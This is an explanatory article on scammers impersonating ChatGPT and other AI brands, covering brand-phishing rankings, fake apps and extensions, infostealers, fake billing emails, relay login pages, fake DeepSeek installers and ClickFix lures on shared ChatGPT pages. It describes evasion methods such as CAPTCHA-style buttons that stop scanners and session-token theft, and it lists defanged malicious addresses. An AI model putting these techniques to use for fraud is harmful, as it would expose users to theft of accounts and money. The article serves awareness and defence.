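# ChatGPT among the brands most impersonated by online scammers

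## What brand phishing is and what a ranking of brands counts

Phishing uses a false message or website to trick someone into giving up secrets or money, or into running harmful software. In brand phishing, the scammer poses as a well-known company or product, usually Microsoft, Google or Apple. In July 2026, *Which Brands Are Impersonated Most?*, a quarterly survey by the security company Check Point, ranked ChatGPT among the ten most imitated brands for the first time. ChatGPT came tenth in the list that IT-Online printed, with 1.1% of attempts, compared with 22.6% for Microsoft.

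ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. It answers questions and carries out tasks that users describe in everyday language. Individuals can use it free or pay for more, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists four plans for them: Free, Go, Plus and Pro.

Some definitions of phishing are broader than others. NIST's glossary entry *phishing*, from the US standards agency, collects eight official definitions, all concerning information that the victim gives away. IEEE's *Phishing*, from the engineers' association, also includes tricking people into installing malicious software. So does *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports of phishing. The broader definition suits brand phishing better, since a fake software update can use a company's name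 just as a fake login page does.

Many phishing emails don't use anyone else's name. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, used a language model to sort 2.9 million phishing emails that APWG collected between June 2025 and June 2026. The sender posed as a company in 63.5% of them and as a government body in 4.1%. The remaining third did neither, and most romance scams and extortion threats fall into this group.

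### What the scammer is after

Scammers who impersonate a brand mostly want payment, control of the victim's device, or credentials, which are passwords, codes or tokens that give access to an account. Check Point's *The Phishing Paradox*, the company's survey for early 2026, describes a copy of WhatsApp's web page that showed visitors a QR code. Anyone who scanned it could link their WhatsApp account to a session the attacker controlled, without typing a password.

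Payment scams try to get card details or money directly. In June 2026, Check Point recorded a fake OpenAI notice about a failed ChatGPT Plus payment, which led to a page that asked for full credit card details. Earlier that year, a fake PlayStation shop let visitors browse and fill a cart, then told them to pay by direct bank transfer.

To achieve the third aim, control of the device, the scammer must get the victim to run software. Check Point found a fake Adobe Acrobat page whose installer put ConnectWise, a remote-access program, on the visitor's computer, giving the attacker control of it. This damage is harder to contain than that from a stolen card, which a bank can cancel.

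### Why a familiar name helps, and Microsoft's most of all

Check Point says people treat a message as routine if it seems to come from a company they already deal with, because their trust in the company transfers to the message. This is a security vendor's explanation, but research at NIST is consistent with it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2023) summarised that research as showing that whether someone clicks depends on cues they can see in the message and on their own context.

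Impersonating a widely used brand makes a scam email more likely to fit the recipient's circumstances. A scammer who writes to strangers doesn't know what they subscribe to. A false bill from a company with ten thousand customers would puzzle nearly everyone who got it, but one for ChatGPT will reach many people who pay for the service. Mertens (2026), in *Phishing Campaigns Targeting AI Solutions Providers*, found one on the last day of July and noted that billing usually renews at the end of the month. The email played on the fear of losing access.

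Audience size does not appear to explain Microsoft's twentyfold lead over ChatGPT in phishing, though. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to the Chinese outlet DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report. At its January earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported over 450 million paid commercial seats, or individual subscriptions, for its Microsoft 365 office software. The company gave no newer total in July, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimated roughly 464 million. The comparison is rough because weekly users and paid seats are different measures, and the seats exclude Microsoft's consumer accounts.

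The Microsoft login stands out because it gives access to so much. According to Check Point's *Attackers Are Turning Microsoft’s Trusted Login System Into Their Latest Phishing Weapon*, an intruder with the right permissions can reach the victim's mail, files, calendar and Teams chats, and the company sites open to that employee. The intruder can also send mail from the victim's address, which colleagues have good reason to trust.

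Thieves can also move quickly once they get into a work account. In September Microsoft (2026) described intrusions that began with a phone call from someone posing as the IT helpdesk. In one, the thief probably used an adversary-in-the-middle attack, a fake login page that relays the victim's entries to the real one. Two minutes after the first sign-in attempt, the thief was looking through the list of applications open to that employee. By the eleventh minute the session was requesting document sites and the mailbox, and by the sixteenth it had got into Teams services and an internal business application. Microsoft notes that sign-in records do not prove that anyone opened a particular document. Even so, a card number stolen through a fake ChatGPT bill does not give a thief comparable access.

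### How to read a web address

Most of these scams depend on a web address that looks right at a glance. The part to check is the one somebody had to register, which Veit, Mossano and colleagues (2026) call the registrable domain in *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails*. It consists of the ending, such as .com or .net, and the one word before it. Athabasca University's *Decoding Links & URLs* describes it as the last two parts of the host name, or sometimes three, because endings such as .co.uk have two parts.

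You can find it by ignoring "https://" and everything from the next slash onwards, then splitting what remains at the dots and reading from the right. Here is the address of a page that Check Point reported in early 2026 as an imitation of Microsoft's login service. Security researchers conventionally add square brackets to "defang" such an address, so that nobody can click on it by accident.

login[.]microsoftonline[.]com[.]office[.]sibis-office365[.]mtigroup[.]myshn[.]net

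Someone reading from the left sees "login", "microsoftonline" and "com", which together make up the address of Microsoft's real login page, and may stop there. But the address continues, and its registered domain, myshn[.]net, is at the right-hand end. The six parts before it are subdomains. Whoever controls a domain can put any words there, including another company's name, without anyone's permission. *DomainLynx* (2024) points out that the deception works especially well on phones, because the address bar may not have room for the whole address.

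This reading shows whose domain it is, but not whether the page is hostile. Check Point based that judgement on the page's behaviour. The page asked for an email address, tried to send a verification code, then asked for a password and ended at a login screen that did not work.

A lookalike domain is a web address that someone has registered or arranged to resemble that of a real company. The Microsoft example is of the arranged sort. Veit and colleagues also describe several ways to register a resemblance:

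- extra words around the brand, as in the false PlayStation shop's playstation-stores[.]com
- the right name with a different ending, such as .net for .com
- a small misspelling, such as "mircosoft", or "rn" in place of "m"
- a letter from another alphabet that looks the same on the screen, such as a Cyrillic "e"

Reading from the right helps less with these, because the registered name itself is the imitation and a reader has to know the genuine name to spot it. Companies make this harder by owning addresses that look just as doubtful. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) gives microsoft365[.]com and google-web[.]com as examples of addresses that belong to the real firms.

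### How a ranking comes about

A ranking of brands begins with an observer, typically a security company or an association that collects reports. The observer records phishing attempts, assigns each to the brand it imitates and divides by the total. A brand's share is the percentage of all brand phishing attempts recorded by one observer that imitate that brand:

share = 100 × (attempts that imitate the brand) ÷ (all brand phishing attempts that the observer recorded)

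The arithmetic is simple, but deciding what counts as an attempt is difficult and greatly affects the ranking. Suppose an observer records 1,000 attempts in a quarter, all of them emails. The senders pose as a mail service in 500, a bank in 300 and a chatbot in 200. The chatbot's share is 20%, and it ranks last of the three.

The observer could instead count the web pages that the emails link to. Scammers imitating the mail service send everybody to the same 10 pages. Those imitating the bank build a new page for every five emails, which makes 60, and those imitating the chatbot use 30. The bank then accounts for 60% of the 100 pages. The observer could also count only the clicks that its software blocked. If the chatbot emails went out on the day when subscriptions renew, and more people fell for them as a result, 40 of the 100 blocked clicks might lead to a fake chatbot page.

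| What the observer counts | Total | Mail service | Bank | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Web pages | 100 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Blocked clicks | 100 | 35% | 25% | 40% |

Each brand leads one row, and the scammers did exactly the same things in all three.

The chatbot's share also depends on which emails are included in the total. If the observer had recorded another 500 phishing emails that don't imitate anyone, and divided by all 1,500, the share would fall from 20% to 13.3%. A share doesn't measure volume either. If every gang sent twice as many emails the next quarter, the chatbot's count would rise from 200 to 400, but its share would stay at 20%.

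Real counts differ in the same way. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* lists 2.20 million reports, 1.45 million attacks and 1.13 million domain names for May to July 2026. APWG prefers to count sites rather than links, because scammers may advertise a single site through thousands of customised links. The leading brand also varies. PayPal was the most impersonated brand in the emails studied by Park and colleagues, and Microsoft was not in the top five. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) counted domain names, and WhatsApp came first.

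Then a person or program has to decide which brand an attempt imitates. Mashood and Nabeel searched for brand names inside the registered domain, and Logitech, the maker of mice and keyboards, ranked second with 5,900 domains. Their program searched for the letters "logi", which also begin the word "login", so many of those domains probably don't imitate Logitech. The same method would miss the myshn[.]net address, because Microsoft's name appears only in the subdomains. Park and colleagues classified the email message instead, so they miss any brand that appears only on the linked page.

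A count can also include genuine company addresses by mistake. In a study of brand ownership, Mashood and Nabeel asked four language models whether particular addresses belonged to particular companies. The models correctly identified at most about a quarter of the companies' own addresses from their training alone, and between two-thirds and four-fifths when they had access to registration records.

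Rankings also differ on whether they count a product separately from its maker. Park and colleagues put iCloud under Apple, while Check Point lists LinkedIn separately from Microsoft, which owns it. Mashood and Nabeel's list of 36 much-imitated brands has separate entries for OpenAI and ChatGPT. An observer using separate entries could reasonably count the fake billing email of June 2026 under either, because it carried OpenAI's branding and concerned a ChatGPT subscription.

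### Impersonation, AI-written scams and breaches

ChatGPT's 1.1% in the ranking reflects how often scammers used its name, not how much phishing AI writes. Check Point's cases from the same quarter include a fake PayPal login page with a distorted logo, which the company took as a likely sign of an AI image tool. That page counts towards PayPal. In the experiments of *PhishGen* (2026), language models also imitated the pages of brands that aren't AI brands, namely Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo. Conversely, a person with a copy of OpenAI's logo can make a fake ChatGPT bill without using AI.

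Impersonation also differs from a breach, in which an intruder gets into a company's own systems. Check Point says that a company whose brand is imitated has not lost any passwords or mailboxes, though its reputation may suffer. Someone who types a ChatGPT password into a fake page has lost control of one account, but OpenAI's servers need not have been involved. The scammer who sends the false bill needs a list of email addresses and a page that accepts card numbers.

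## Fake ChatGPT apps, extensions and websites, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a website in November 2022 and offered no phone app for almost six months. By late February 2023 the service had over 100 million users, according to Cyble's *The Growing Threat of ChatGPT-Based Phishing Attacks* (2023). App store searches for ChatGPT in those months returned many apps, none of them made by OpenAI. OpenAI released its first official app on 18 May 2023, only for iPhones in the US. *Introducing the ChatGPT app for iOS* (OpenAI, 2023) said an Android version would follow "soon".

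### Apps that charged for a free service

An early fake, "ChatGPT Chat GPT AI With GPT-3", reached Apple's App Store around 19 December 2022. It charged $7.99 a week or $49.99 a year for unlimited use of a chatbot that was free on the web. MacRumors' *Sketchy ChatGPT App Soars Up App Store Charts, Charges $7.99 Weekly Subscription* (2023) found no sign of a link to OpenAI. The developer traded as "Social Media Apps & Game Sports health Run Hiking Runing fitness tracking". Apple's reviewers had nevertheless approved the app several times. It was the second most popular productivity app in the US store on 9 January 2023 and was gone the next day.

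The security company Sophos uses the term "fleeceware" for apps that charge a high recurring price for something that is free elsewhere and push users into subscribing. On 17 May 2023, the day before the official ChatGPT app came out, Sophos (2023) reported on its investigation of five fleeceware apps that claimed to run on ChatGPT.

"Chat GBT" was an Android app with a logo much like OpenAI's. It answered three questions and then locked. The default way to continue was a free three-day trial, which became a $10-a-month subscription unless the user cancelled. The same developer's iPhone version charged $6 a week, or $312 a year. Deleting the app didn't stop the payments, because the subscription was tied to the user's app store account.

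The apps' earnings varied widely. The app tracker Sensor Tower estimated that in March 2023 Chat GBT earned under $5,000 on Android and over $10,000 on the iPhone. An app called Genie earned far more. Sophos reported over $700,000 in a month in *“FleeceGPT” mobile apps target AI-curious to rake in cash*, but $1 million in its press release. Genie is also the weakest case of impersonation among these apps, because it had its own name and worked more or less as advertised for four questions a day before asking for $7 a week.

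Sophos said the app stores rarely reject fleeceware because it doesn't take private data or attack the phone, and its developers follow the letter of the rules. Sophos also argued that Apple had little financial reason to act, since it kept 30% of a subscription's revenue in the first year and 15% after that. Google removed the apps that Sophos reported. Apple had acknowledged the report but taken no action by the time Sophos published its findings.

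Cyble identified more than 50 fake or malicious Android apps that used the ChatGPT icon. One was named ChatGPT but contained no chatbot. It checked which mobile network the phone was on, then sent a text message to a premium number, which signed the owner up for a paid service without their knowledge. Cyble found similar billing fraud in five other apps. An app called "AI photo" copied call logs, contacts and text messages. Some of the more than 50 apps did nothing worse than show advertisements.

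When the official ChatGPT app appeared, MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches Official ChatGPT App for iPhone and iPad* (2023) described many of its unofficial predecessors as "little better than scam apps". Users now had a specific publisher's name to look for, and OpenAI's help page still advises them to check for it.

### Lookalike websites

Unit 42 (2023), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that monthly registrations of domains related to ChatGPT rose by 910% between November 2022 and early April 2023. It also reported that related "squatting" domains in its logs of web address lookups grew by 17,818% over the same period. Squatting domains, such as openai[.]us and chatgpt[.]jobs, use a brand's name but don't belong to its owner.

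Both percentages are high largely because they are measured from November 2022, when hardly anyone had heard of ChatGPT. The absolute numbers are more modest. People registered more than 300 related domains shortly after Microsoft announced a new version of Bing in February. Unit 42's web filter detected malicious ChatGPT-related addresses at most 118 times a day. Most of the squatting domains the researchers had found hosted nothing malicious in early April, though their owners could have changed that at any time.

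In *Fake Websites Related to ChatGPT Pose High Risk* (2023), Check Point Research counted 13,296 new domains related to ChatGPT or OpenAI from January through April 2023. It judged one in 25 of them, about 530, to be "malicious or potentially malicious". Dark Reading's *How to Spot a ChatGPT Phishing Website* later dropped "potentially malicious" and described one in 25 as malicious.

A later study by Unit 42 classed 28.75% of domains as suspicious, about seven times Check Point's 4%. It covered a longer period, from November 2022 into early 2024, and a wider set of names. It collected every new domain that contained a word associated with generative AI, such as "chatgpt", "prompt" or "sora", and found about 225 a day. Its figure also reflects a broader definition of "suspicious" that included domains hosting grayware, which is unwanted software that is not clearly malicious.

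The hostile sites were mostly built to get visitors to install software. Cyble followed the links on a social media page that posed as OpenAI's and had gained a substantial following with videos and posts about AI tools. Some posts led to a copy of OpenAI's website with a button marked "DOWNLOAD FOR WINDOWS". The button downloaded a compressed file containing an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and files from a computer. On another copy of the site, the thieves had changed only the link behind the "TRY CHATGPT" button.

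Cyble and Unit 42 both found that chat-gpt-online-pc[.]com was distributing malware. Help Net Security's *Users looking for ChatGPT apps get malware instead* pointed out at the time that ChatGPT was only available on the web, so visitors who knew this could have recognized a Windows download as fake.

Scammers used other sites to seek money directly. On a page at pay[.]chatgpt-oracle[.]com, they asked for card details and an email address, although ChatGPT had a free version. Another site, x2chatgpt[.]org, used OpenAI's logo and Elon Musk's name to promote a fake giveaway of $100 million in cryptocurrency.

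Sellers also took advantage of ChatGPT's absence from some countries. Between October 2023 and February 2024, somebody registered 13 domains aimed at users in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer the service. According to Unit 42, visitors could ask ChatGPT two questions before they had to buy credits. The site also offered an Android app that asked for access to sensitive data.

### A browser extension that took over Facebook accounts

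In March 2023 the security company Guardio analyzed "Quick access to Chat GPT", a browser extension (a small program that adds a function to a browser such as Chrome). Guardio's *FakeGPT* (2023) describes how scammers advertised the extension and used it to hijack accounts.

The scheme started with malvertising, paid advertisements that lead to scams or malware. Sponsored Facebook posts promised a quick way to use ChatGPT from the browser. Users then installed the extension from Google's official Chrome store, so checking the web address at this stage would not have exposed the scam.

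Once installed, the extension worked as advertised. Clicking its icon opened a small window where users could type questions. The extension sent these to OpenAI through its official API and returned real answers. But asking a question also triggered the theft in the background.

The theft relied on session tokens. A session token is data that a site gives a browser after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Browsers usually store it in a small file called a cookie. Because the extension ran inside the browser, its requests to Facebook carried the user's token, and Facebook treated them as coming from the user. Facebook also checks which site a request comes from, so the extension changed that part of each request to "facebook.com". The user had already logged in, so the thieves didn't need the password or the additional proof of identity that multi-factor authentication requires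 at login.

The extension then copied every cookie in the browser, including session tokens for Google, YouTube and Twitter. If the user managed a business on Facebook, it also collected details of the pages and advertising accounts, including the credit balance. It sent all this data to a server at api2[.]openai-service[.]workers[.]dev. The address includes "openai-service", but the registered domain is workers[.]dev, which belongs to a general hosting service.

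Guardio expected the thieves to sell most of what they collected. But if a victim's account had a popular business page and money for advertising, the extension added a Facebook application to the account and approved it without any action by the victim. The application used the name and icon of Messenger Kids, a real Facebook product, and requested every available permission. The thieves could then run sponsored posts in the victim's name and at the victim's expense, and use them to advertise the extension to new victims.

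More than 2,000 people a day installed the extension from 3 March, and Google had removed it by 9 March, after a report from Guardio. That suggests roughly 12,000 installations. According to Guardio's technical account, the data theft began when a user asked a question, and only valuable accounts got the rogue application. The thieves therefore probably took full control of far fewer accounts, although Guardio also wrote that every user had their Facebook account stolen.

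Unit 42 found the same campaign through a lookalike site, chatgptforchrome[.]com, whose "Add to Chrome" link led to an extension called "AI ChatGPT". The extension's Chrome store identifier matches one on Guardio's list, and Unit 42 also found code in it for stealing Facebook account details.

A second extension appeared within days of the first one's removal. Guardio's *“FakeGPT” #2* (2023) dates its spread from 14 March, the day OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. People who searched Google for "Chat GPT 4" saw an advertisement that led, through a landing page, to "Chat GPT For Google" in the Chrome store. Its makers had copied a popular extension whose code was public. The copy worked like the original, except that when installed it encrypted the user's Facebook cookies and sent them out disguised as a routine check for a new version.

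Over 9,000 people had installed the copy by the time Google removed it on 22 March, a few hours after Guardio reported it. The copy stole Facebook session tokens at installation, so users who were logged in to Facebook had probably lost theirs.

According to Guardio, the new owners of hijacked profiles change the login details, name and picture, then use the profiles to sell likes, run advertisements or spread propaganda. One page, hijacked from a seller of recreational vehicles on 4 March, ended up promoting the Islamic State group. The hijacking happened ten days before the second extension began to spread, so it was part of the wider trade in stolen accounts and was not caused by that extension.

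Meta (2023), which owns Facebook, reported in early May that since March it had found around ten malware families, or groups of related programs, that used ChatGPT and similar themes to take over accounts. It had also blocked more than 1,000 distinct ChatGPT-themed malicious addresses on its platforms. Neither figure measures how many people lost an account. Meta, too, had seen extensions that contained a working chatbot, which it thought was there to avoid suspicion from the official stores.

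The thieves were targeting Facebook business accounts before ChatGPT existed. Unit 42 traces these attacks to July 2022, when researchers discovered an infostealer called Ducktail. After Meta began blocking the ChatGPT links, many of the groups changed their bait to Google's chatbot Bard or to marketing help for TikTok. DFRLab's *Malware masquerading as Google Bard ads targets millions of Facebook users* (2023) had already found hijacked pages renamed "Google Bard" in April, including one belonging to a Georgian television network.

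### How infostealers collect ChatGPT logins

In June 2023, news spread that more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts were for sale on criminal marketplaces. The logins had come from users' own computers, and the figure came from the security company Group-IB (2023), which had counted 101,134 infected devices with saved ChatGPT credentials.

Meta explained how NodeStealer, an infostealer disguised as a PDF or spreadsheet, stole logins from browsers. Browsers encrypt the passwords and cookies they save, but keep the decryption key on the same computer. NodeStealer read the key from the browser's files, decrypted the cookies and looked for a Facebook session. If it found one, it also decrypted the saved passwords and sent the stolen data to its operator.

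NodeStealer targeted Facebook, Gmail and Outlook accounts, but most infostealers take whatever they find, which Group-IB says includes saved credentials, bank card details, cryptocurrency wallets, cookies and browsing history. They put the data from an infected computer into a file known as a log. According to KELA, another security company, criminals sell stolen credentials in bulk, one account at a time or by subscription, and sometimes give them away.

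Group-IB searched infostealer logs offered for sale between June 2022 and May 2023 for ChatGPT logins. The company's monthly chart starts at 74, according to *100,000 ChatGPT Account Details Discovered on Dark Web by Cybersecurity Firm* (2023), and peaks at 26,802 in the final month. ChatGPT did not exist in June 2022, so the earliest entries were presumably logins for other OpenAI services. Raccoon, an infostealer that criminals can rent without much technical skill, stole 78,348 of the logins, Maddison reports in *OpenAI says it's your fault your ChatGPT account got breached*. OpenAI blamed "commodity malware on people’s devices and not an OpenAI breach".

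Group-IB's description of the logs supports OpenAI on this point. The count is also weak evidence of impersonation, because the logs could include people who downloaded a fake ChatGPT program as well as people who opened a fake invoice and had a ChatGPT password saved. Much of the rise over the year would have occurred anyway as more people opened accounts. The 101,134 devices come to about one for every thousand users, based on Cyble's figure of 100 million.

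The number of stolen logs kept rising through 2023. Group-IB (2024) found more than 225,000 logs with ChatGPT credentials for sale between January and October, with a peak of 33,080 in October. By then, most of the logs came from a different infostealer, LummaC2. The two totals both cover January to May 2023, so adding them would count many devices twice.

A stolen ChatGPT login is valuable because the service saves past conversations by default, and Group-IB warned that employees were pasting confidential letters and company code into it. Check Point Research had also reported a trade in stolen premium accounts, which gave buyers in countries where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT unlimited access to it.

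Claims that OpenAI had been breached resurfaced in early 2025, when a seller advertised 20 million of its accounts. KELA compared a sample with its collection of infostealer data, and TechRadar's *Hackers offer 20 million OpenAI credentials for sale* reported that every credential in the sample matched an account in that collection. This suggests that the sample came from infostealer malware, as in 2023, but doesn't prove that the seller had 20 million accounts.

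### The false OpenAI bill of October 2024

Barracuda's *Cybercriminals impersonate OpenAI in large-scale phishing attack*, published on 31 October 2024, describes an email sent to businesses around the world. The sender posed as OpenAI, claimed that the latest payment for a ChatGPT subscription had failed and asked the recipient to update their payment details through a link.

The email came from info@mta[.]topmarinelogistics[.]com, an address with no visible connection to OpenAI. It still passed two standard checks, SPF, which tests whether the sending server has permission to send mail for a domain, and DKIM, which tests a digital signature attached to the message. These checks can confirm that an email came from topmarinelogistics[.]com, but not that the domain is connected to the company named in the text. The senders also included OpenAI's real support address in the message and varied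 the link from one email to the next, possibly to avoid filters.

Barracuda called the campaign large-scale but counted only a little over 1,000 recipients, all contacted from one domain. It found the campaign's lack of sophistication surprising. Barracuda describes a request for payment information, while SecurityWeek's *Businesses Worldwide Targeted in Large-Scale ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* says the senders wanted ChatGPT credentials, though a fake billing page could collect both.

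In the spring of 2023, scammers mostly offered fake versions of ChatGPT. By late 2024, enough businesses paid for ChatGPT that a fake bill could work, so scammers no longer had to build an app or keep a chatbot running. Check Point recorded a similar fake OpenAI bill in June 2026.

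## How scammers used the names of AI services, January 2025 to June 2026

Scammers were still sending the fake OpenAI bill twenty months after Barracuda described it. By then they were also putting the names of AI services on fake login pages and installers, and had begun to run scams through ChatGPT's own website. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026), published on 8 June, describes four campaigns from that spring that used the names of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek or just the word "AI". Microsoft believes that none of the campaigns involved a breach of the companies named.

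### The failed-payment email

In June 2026, Check Point recorded a fake billing email with the message "ChatGPT Plus payment failed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Among Top 10 Most Impersonated Brands in Phishing Attacks* (2026). Check Point described the email only briefly, but Microsoft in May and the Australian email security company MailGuard in July analysed very similar emails step by step.

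Microsoft's example dates from 5 May. The sender appeared as "ChatGPT", and the subject line was "To ensure your ChatGPT Plus continues to work – please update your payment method". The message had a ChatGPT logo at the top and said the account would drop to the free plan unless the recipient entered a new payment method within seven days. The threat is believable because people expect to lose a subscription's extra features when they stop paying.

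A button marked "Update payment method" did not lead straight to the scammers' page. It sent the browser through three genuine services in turn:

- Bitrix24, where companies manage their dealings with customers
- an Amazon address that records who opens an email and clicks on it
- Rebrandly, which makes short links

A recipient who checks where the button in the email leads sees a real company's address, though not OpenAI's. Email filters tend to trust such addresses, and routing the link through one also lets the scammers track who clicks.

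The final site was legendarytrendsbay[.]shop, which was probably an innocent site that the scammers had broken into. They had put their pages in a folder called "ChatGPT", so the name appeared in the address, but only after the domain.

The page first showed only a button marked "Update payment". Pressing it led to a page asking for a name and address, then to another asking for the card number, expiry date and security code. Microsoft calls the button a custom CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. An automated scanner that opened the link without pressing the button would not reach the forms.

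MailGuard's *ChatGPT “Update your payment details” phishing email* (2026) describes an email sent from imi2001[.]co[.]jp under the name "Chat GPT", with a space. Its links for updating payment details and reading a "support article" both opened the same fake checkout page, which imitated the payment processor Stripe and had a form for the victim's card details.

MailGuard's staff entered invented card details. A Visa-branded window appeared and seemed to process the payment. It soon closed, and the checkout page returned with an error message. MailGuard thinks the error is meant to make people try again, perhaps with a different card. The error also seems to confirm the email's claim that the victim's card isn't working.

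The batch of 5 May consisted of 4,500 emails, 97% of them to South Africa. Microsoft saw the wider campaign send up to 100,000 in one day, to Switzerland, Austria and South Africa. Barracuda counted far fewer in 2024, but the two companies see different mail, so we can't use their counts to measure how much the scam had grown. Neither Microsoft nor MailGuard reports how many people gave the scammers their card details.

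### Login pages that relay everything to the real site

The fake bill never asks the victim to log in to anything. Thieves who want a work account have a harder job, because many employers require multi-factor authentication, such as a code from an app or a tap on a phone as well as the password. An adversary-in-the-middle attack gets around this by involving the real site:

1. The victim opens the fake page and types an email address. The thief's server forwards it to the real login service and shows the victim the reply.
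2. The victim types the password, and the server forwards that too.
3. The real service asks for the code or the tap. The victim is expecting this and supplies it.
4. The real service accepts the login and sends back a session token. The token goes to the thief's server, because the login came from there.

The thief can load the token into another browser and use the account until the token expires, as Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* explains. The fake ChatGPT extensions of 2023 copied tokens already in the victim's browser, whereas an adversary-in-the-middle attack collects a new token without the victim having to install anything.

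Microsoft said in September 2026 that its security software was disrupting more than 45,000 of these attacks a month. That figure covers every kind of bait, not just AI services.

One campaign that probably ended this way used the name of Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Microsoft saw its emails sent to people at more than 2,000 organizations between 20 and 22 April 2026. The targets were mostly in the United States (62%), the United Kingdom (18%) and India (9%), and more than half worked in information technology.

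The sender appeared as "Anthropic Teams" or "Anthropic PBC", and the subject was "Claude Appeal Request" with a date. According to the message, the recipient's account had broken the usage policy, Anthropic had opened an appeal, and some features of Claude would be limited until it was settled. The recipient had to open an attached PDF called "Fill and Sign Claude Appeal Form", copy an appeal number and click a link.

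The link opened a page at dash.awaydouble[.]org that checked whether the visitor was human. The next page, at servicing.pureplantcravings[.]com, was headed "Account Appeal Notice" and gave the visitor a one-time access code to copy. Neither domain is connected to Anthropic. The scammers supplied both the appeal number and the code, which make the procedure feel official but don't prove that it is.

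Pressing "Continue" sent phones to one final page and desktop computers to another. Both pages were gone by the time Microsoft investigated, so the company never saw the login page. It inferred from shared domains and the same redirection pattern that victims reached a fake Microsoft sign-in page used for an adversary-in-the-middle attack.

If that is right, the thieves used Claude's name to get into Microsoft accounts. Victims might not have found the change of brand strange, since many people log in to outside services with a work account. The campaign would count under Claude in a ranking based on emails, but under Microsoft in one based on login pages.

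### Fake installers

Other scammers wanted the victim to run a program. On 13 March 2026, one malvertising run targeted more than 66,000 devices, most of them probably home computers. Japan, South Africa, the United States and France were the worst affected.

The scam probably began on free film sites. Someone who clicked on the video player or a pop-up landed on a page offering a nonexistent "Awesome AI Windows plugin" for watching high-quality films free. The download button fetched a file called ProFluxeFlowAi-win-Setup.exe, whose name resembled that of Flux Pro AI, a real tool for making pictures and video. The scammers stored the file on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, so the download came from a well-known address.

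It also carried a valid digital signature, which Windows uses to check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Signed malware tends to escape detection for longer. Criminals had fraudulently obtained the certificate behind this signature from Microsoft's own signing service.

When the victim opened the file, a small window appeared with a "Continue" box to tick. The program did nothing suspicious until someone ticked the box, then installed a downloader that fetched the infostealer Vidar. Microsoft thinks the box was there to defeat the automated tests in which security companies run unknown files on isolated computers.

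Microsoft attributes the campaign to a group it calls Storm-3075, an initial access broker, meaning that it breaks into computers and supplies the access to other criminals. Storm-3075 has also delivered two more loaders or backdoors, Hijack Loader and Oyster, and the infostealer Lumma, and Microsoft believes it does so for several clients. The group got its signatures from Fox Tempest, which signs malware for a fee. The service is expensive, but the cost per victim is low when a campaign reaches tens of thousands of computers.

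Microsoft revoked the certificate and GitHub removed the files, which Microsoft says prevented tens of thousands of further infections. Microsoft has since revoked more than 1,000 certificates linked to Fox Tempest, and in May 2026 it helped disrupt the group's servers.

The plugin barely impersonated anyone. Its makers relied on people's interest in AI, and the plugin has no obvious place in a ranking of brands. The fake installers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI model, are a much clearer case of impersonation.

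DeepSeek previewed its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Within hours, someone opened a GitHub account for an organization called "DeepSeek-V4", copied the company's whale logo and its genuine test results, and posted two files for download. The setup took about 45 minutes. The first victim Microsoft knows of downloaded a file roughly four hours later.

DeepSeek hadn't published V4 on GitHub, so the fake had no official page to compete with there. The fake's maker had also tagged it with likely search phrases, such as "deepseek-v4-download", and added a text file aimed at AI search tools. When Microsoft tried some likely searches on 28 April, the fake was the only result on GitHub for "DeepSeek-V4 installer". In a Bing search for the model's files on GitHub, it ranked above DeepSeek's real page on another site, and on Google the fake and two copies of it took three of the top four places. Microsoft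 found no paid advertisements, so it doesn't class this campaign as malvertising.

A programmer who looked closely could have spotted the fake. It contained no working model code, and a single author had made all nine changes in quick succession. The page named one software licence in its description and another in its settings. But within four days, 91 GitHub accounts, possibly fake, had marked it as a favourite. During that time the scammers repeatedly changed the contents of the downloads but kept the file names. Changing a file's contents makes it harder for antivirus programs to recognize.

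These downloads also installed Vidar. Microsoft found the same loader, the program that fetches the infostealer, under names imitating GPT-5.5, Claude Code, Grok, Kimi, Manus and FraudGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. It had first seen the loader on 12 April, twelve days before DeepSeek announced V4. The scammers were reusing existing malware and naming it after whichever AI product was in the news.

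### Scams on ChatGPT's real website

In December 2025, two security companies reported scams on pages at chatgpt[.]com, OpenAI's genuine domain. Reading the address from the right to find the registered name doesn't expose these scams, because that name is the correct one.

The scammers used ChatGPT's sharing feature, which lets users publish a copy of a conversation at its own web address. They filled the copies with malicious-command lures, which persuade visitors to paste a harmful command into their own computers, often by claiming that the command will fix a fault or prove that they are human. Security companies often call this method ClickFix.

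Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* (2025) reconstructs one infection, which the company began investigating on 5 December. A Mac owner had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". A shared ChatGPT conversation and one from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, appeared near the top of the results. The ChatGPT page had numbered steps, with an assurance that they would not touch personal data. One step was to copy a command into Terminal, the Mac program for running typed commands. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) summarises the victim's steps as "search, click, copy, paste".

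The command downloaded a script that prompted the user for the Mac's password. The script checked the password in the background, then used it to install AMOS, an infostealer for Macs, with full control of the system. AMOS collected saved passwords, session tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found Ledger Wallet or Trezor Suite, two popular wallet programs, it replaced the program with a copy that prompted the owner for their recovery phrase, the list of words that gives access to the money. Another program restarted AMOS within a second whenever it stopped.

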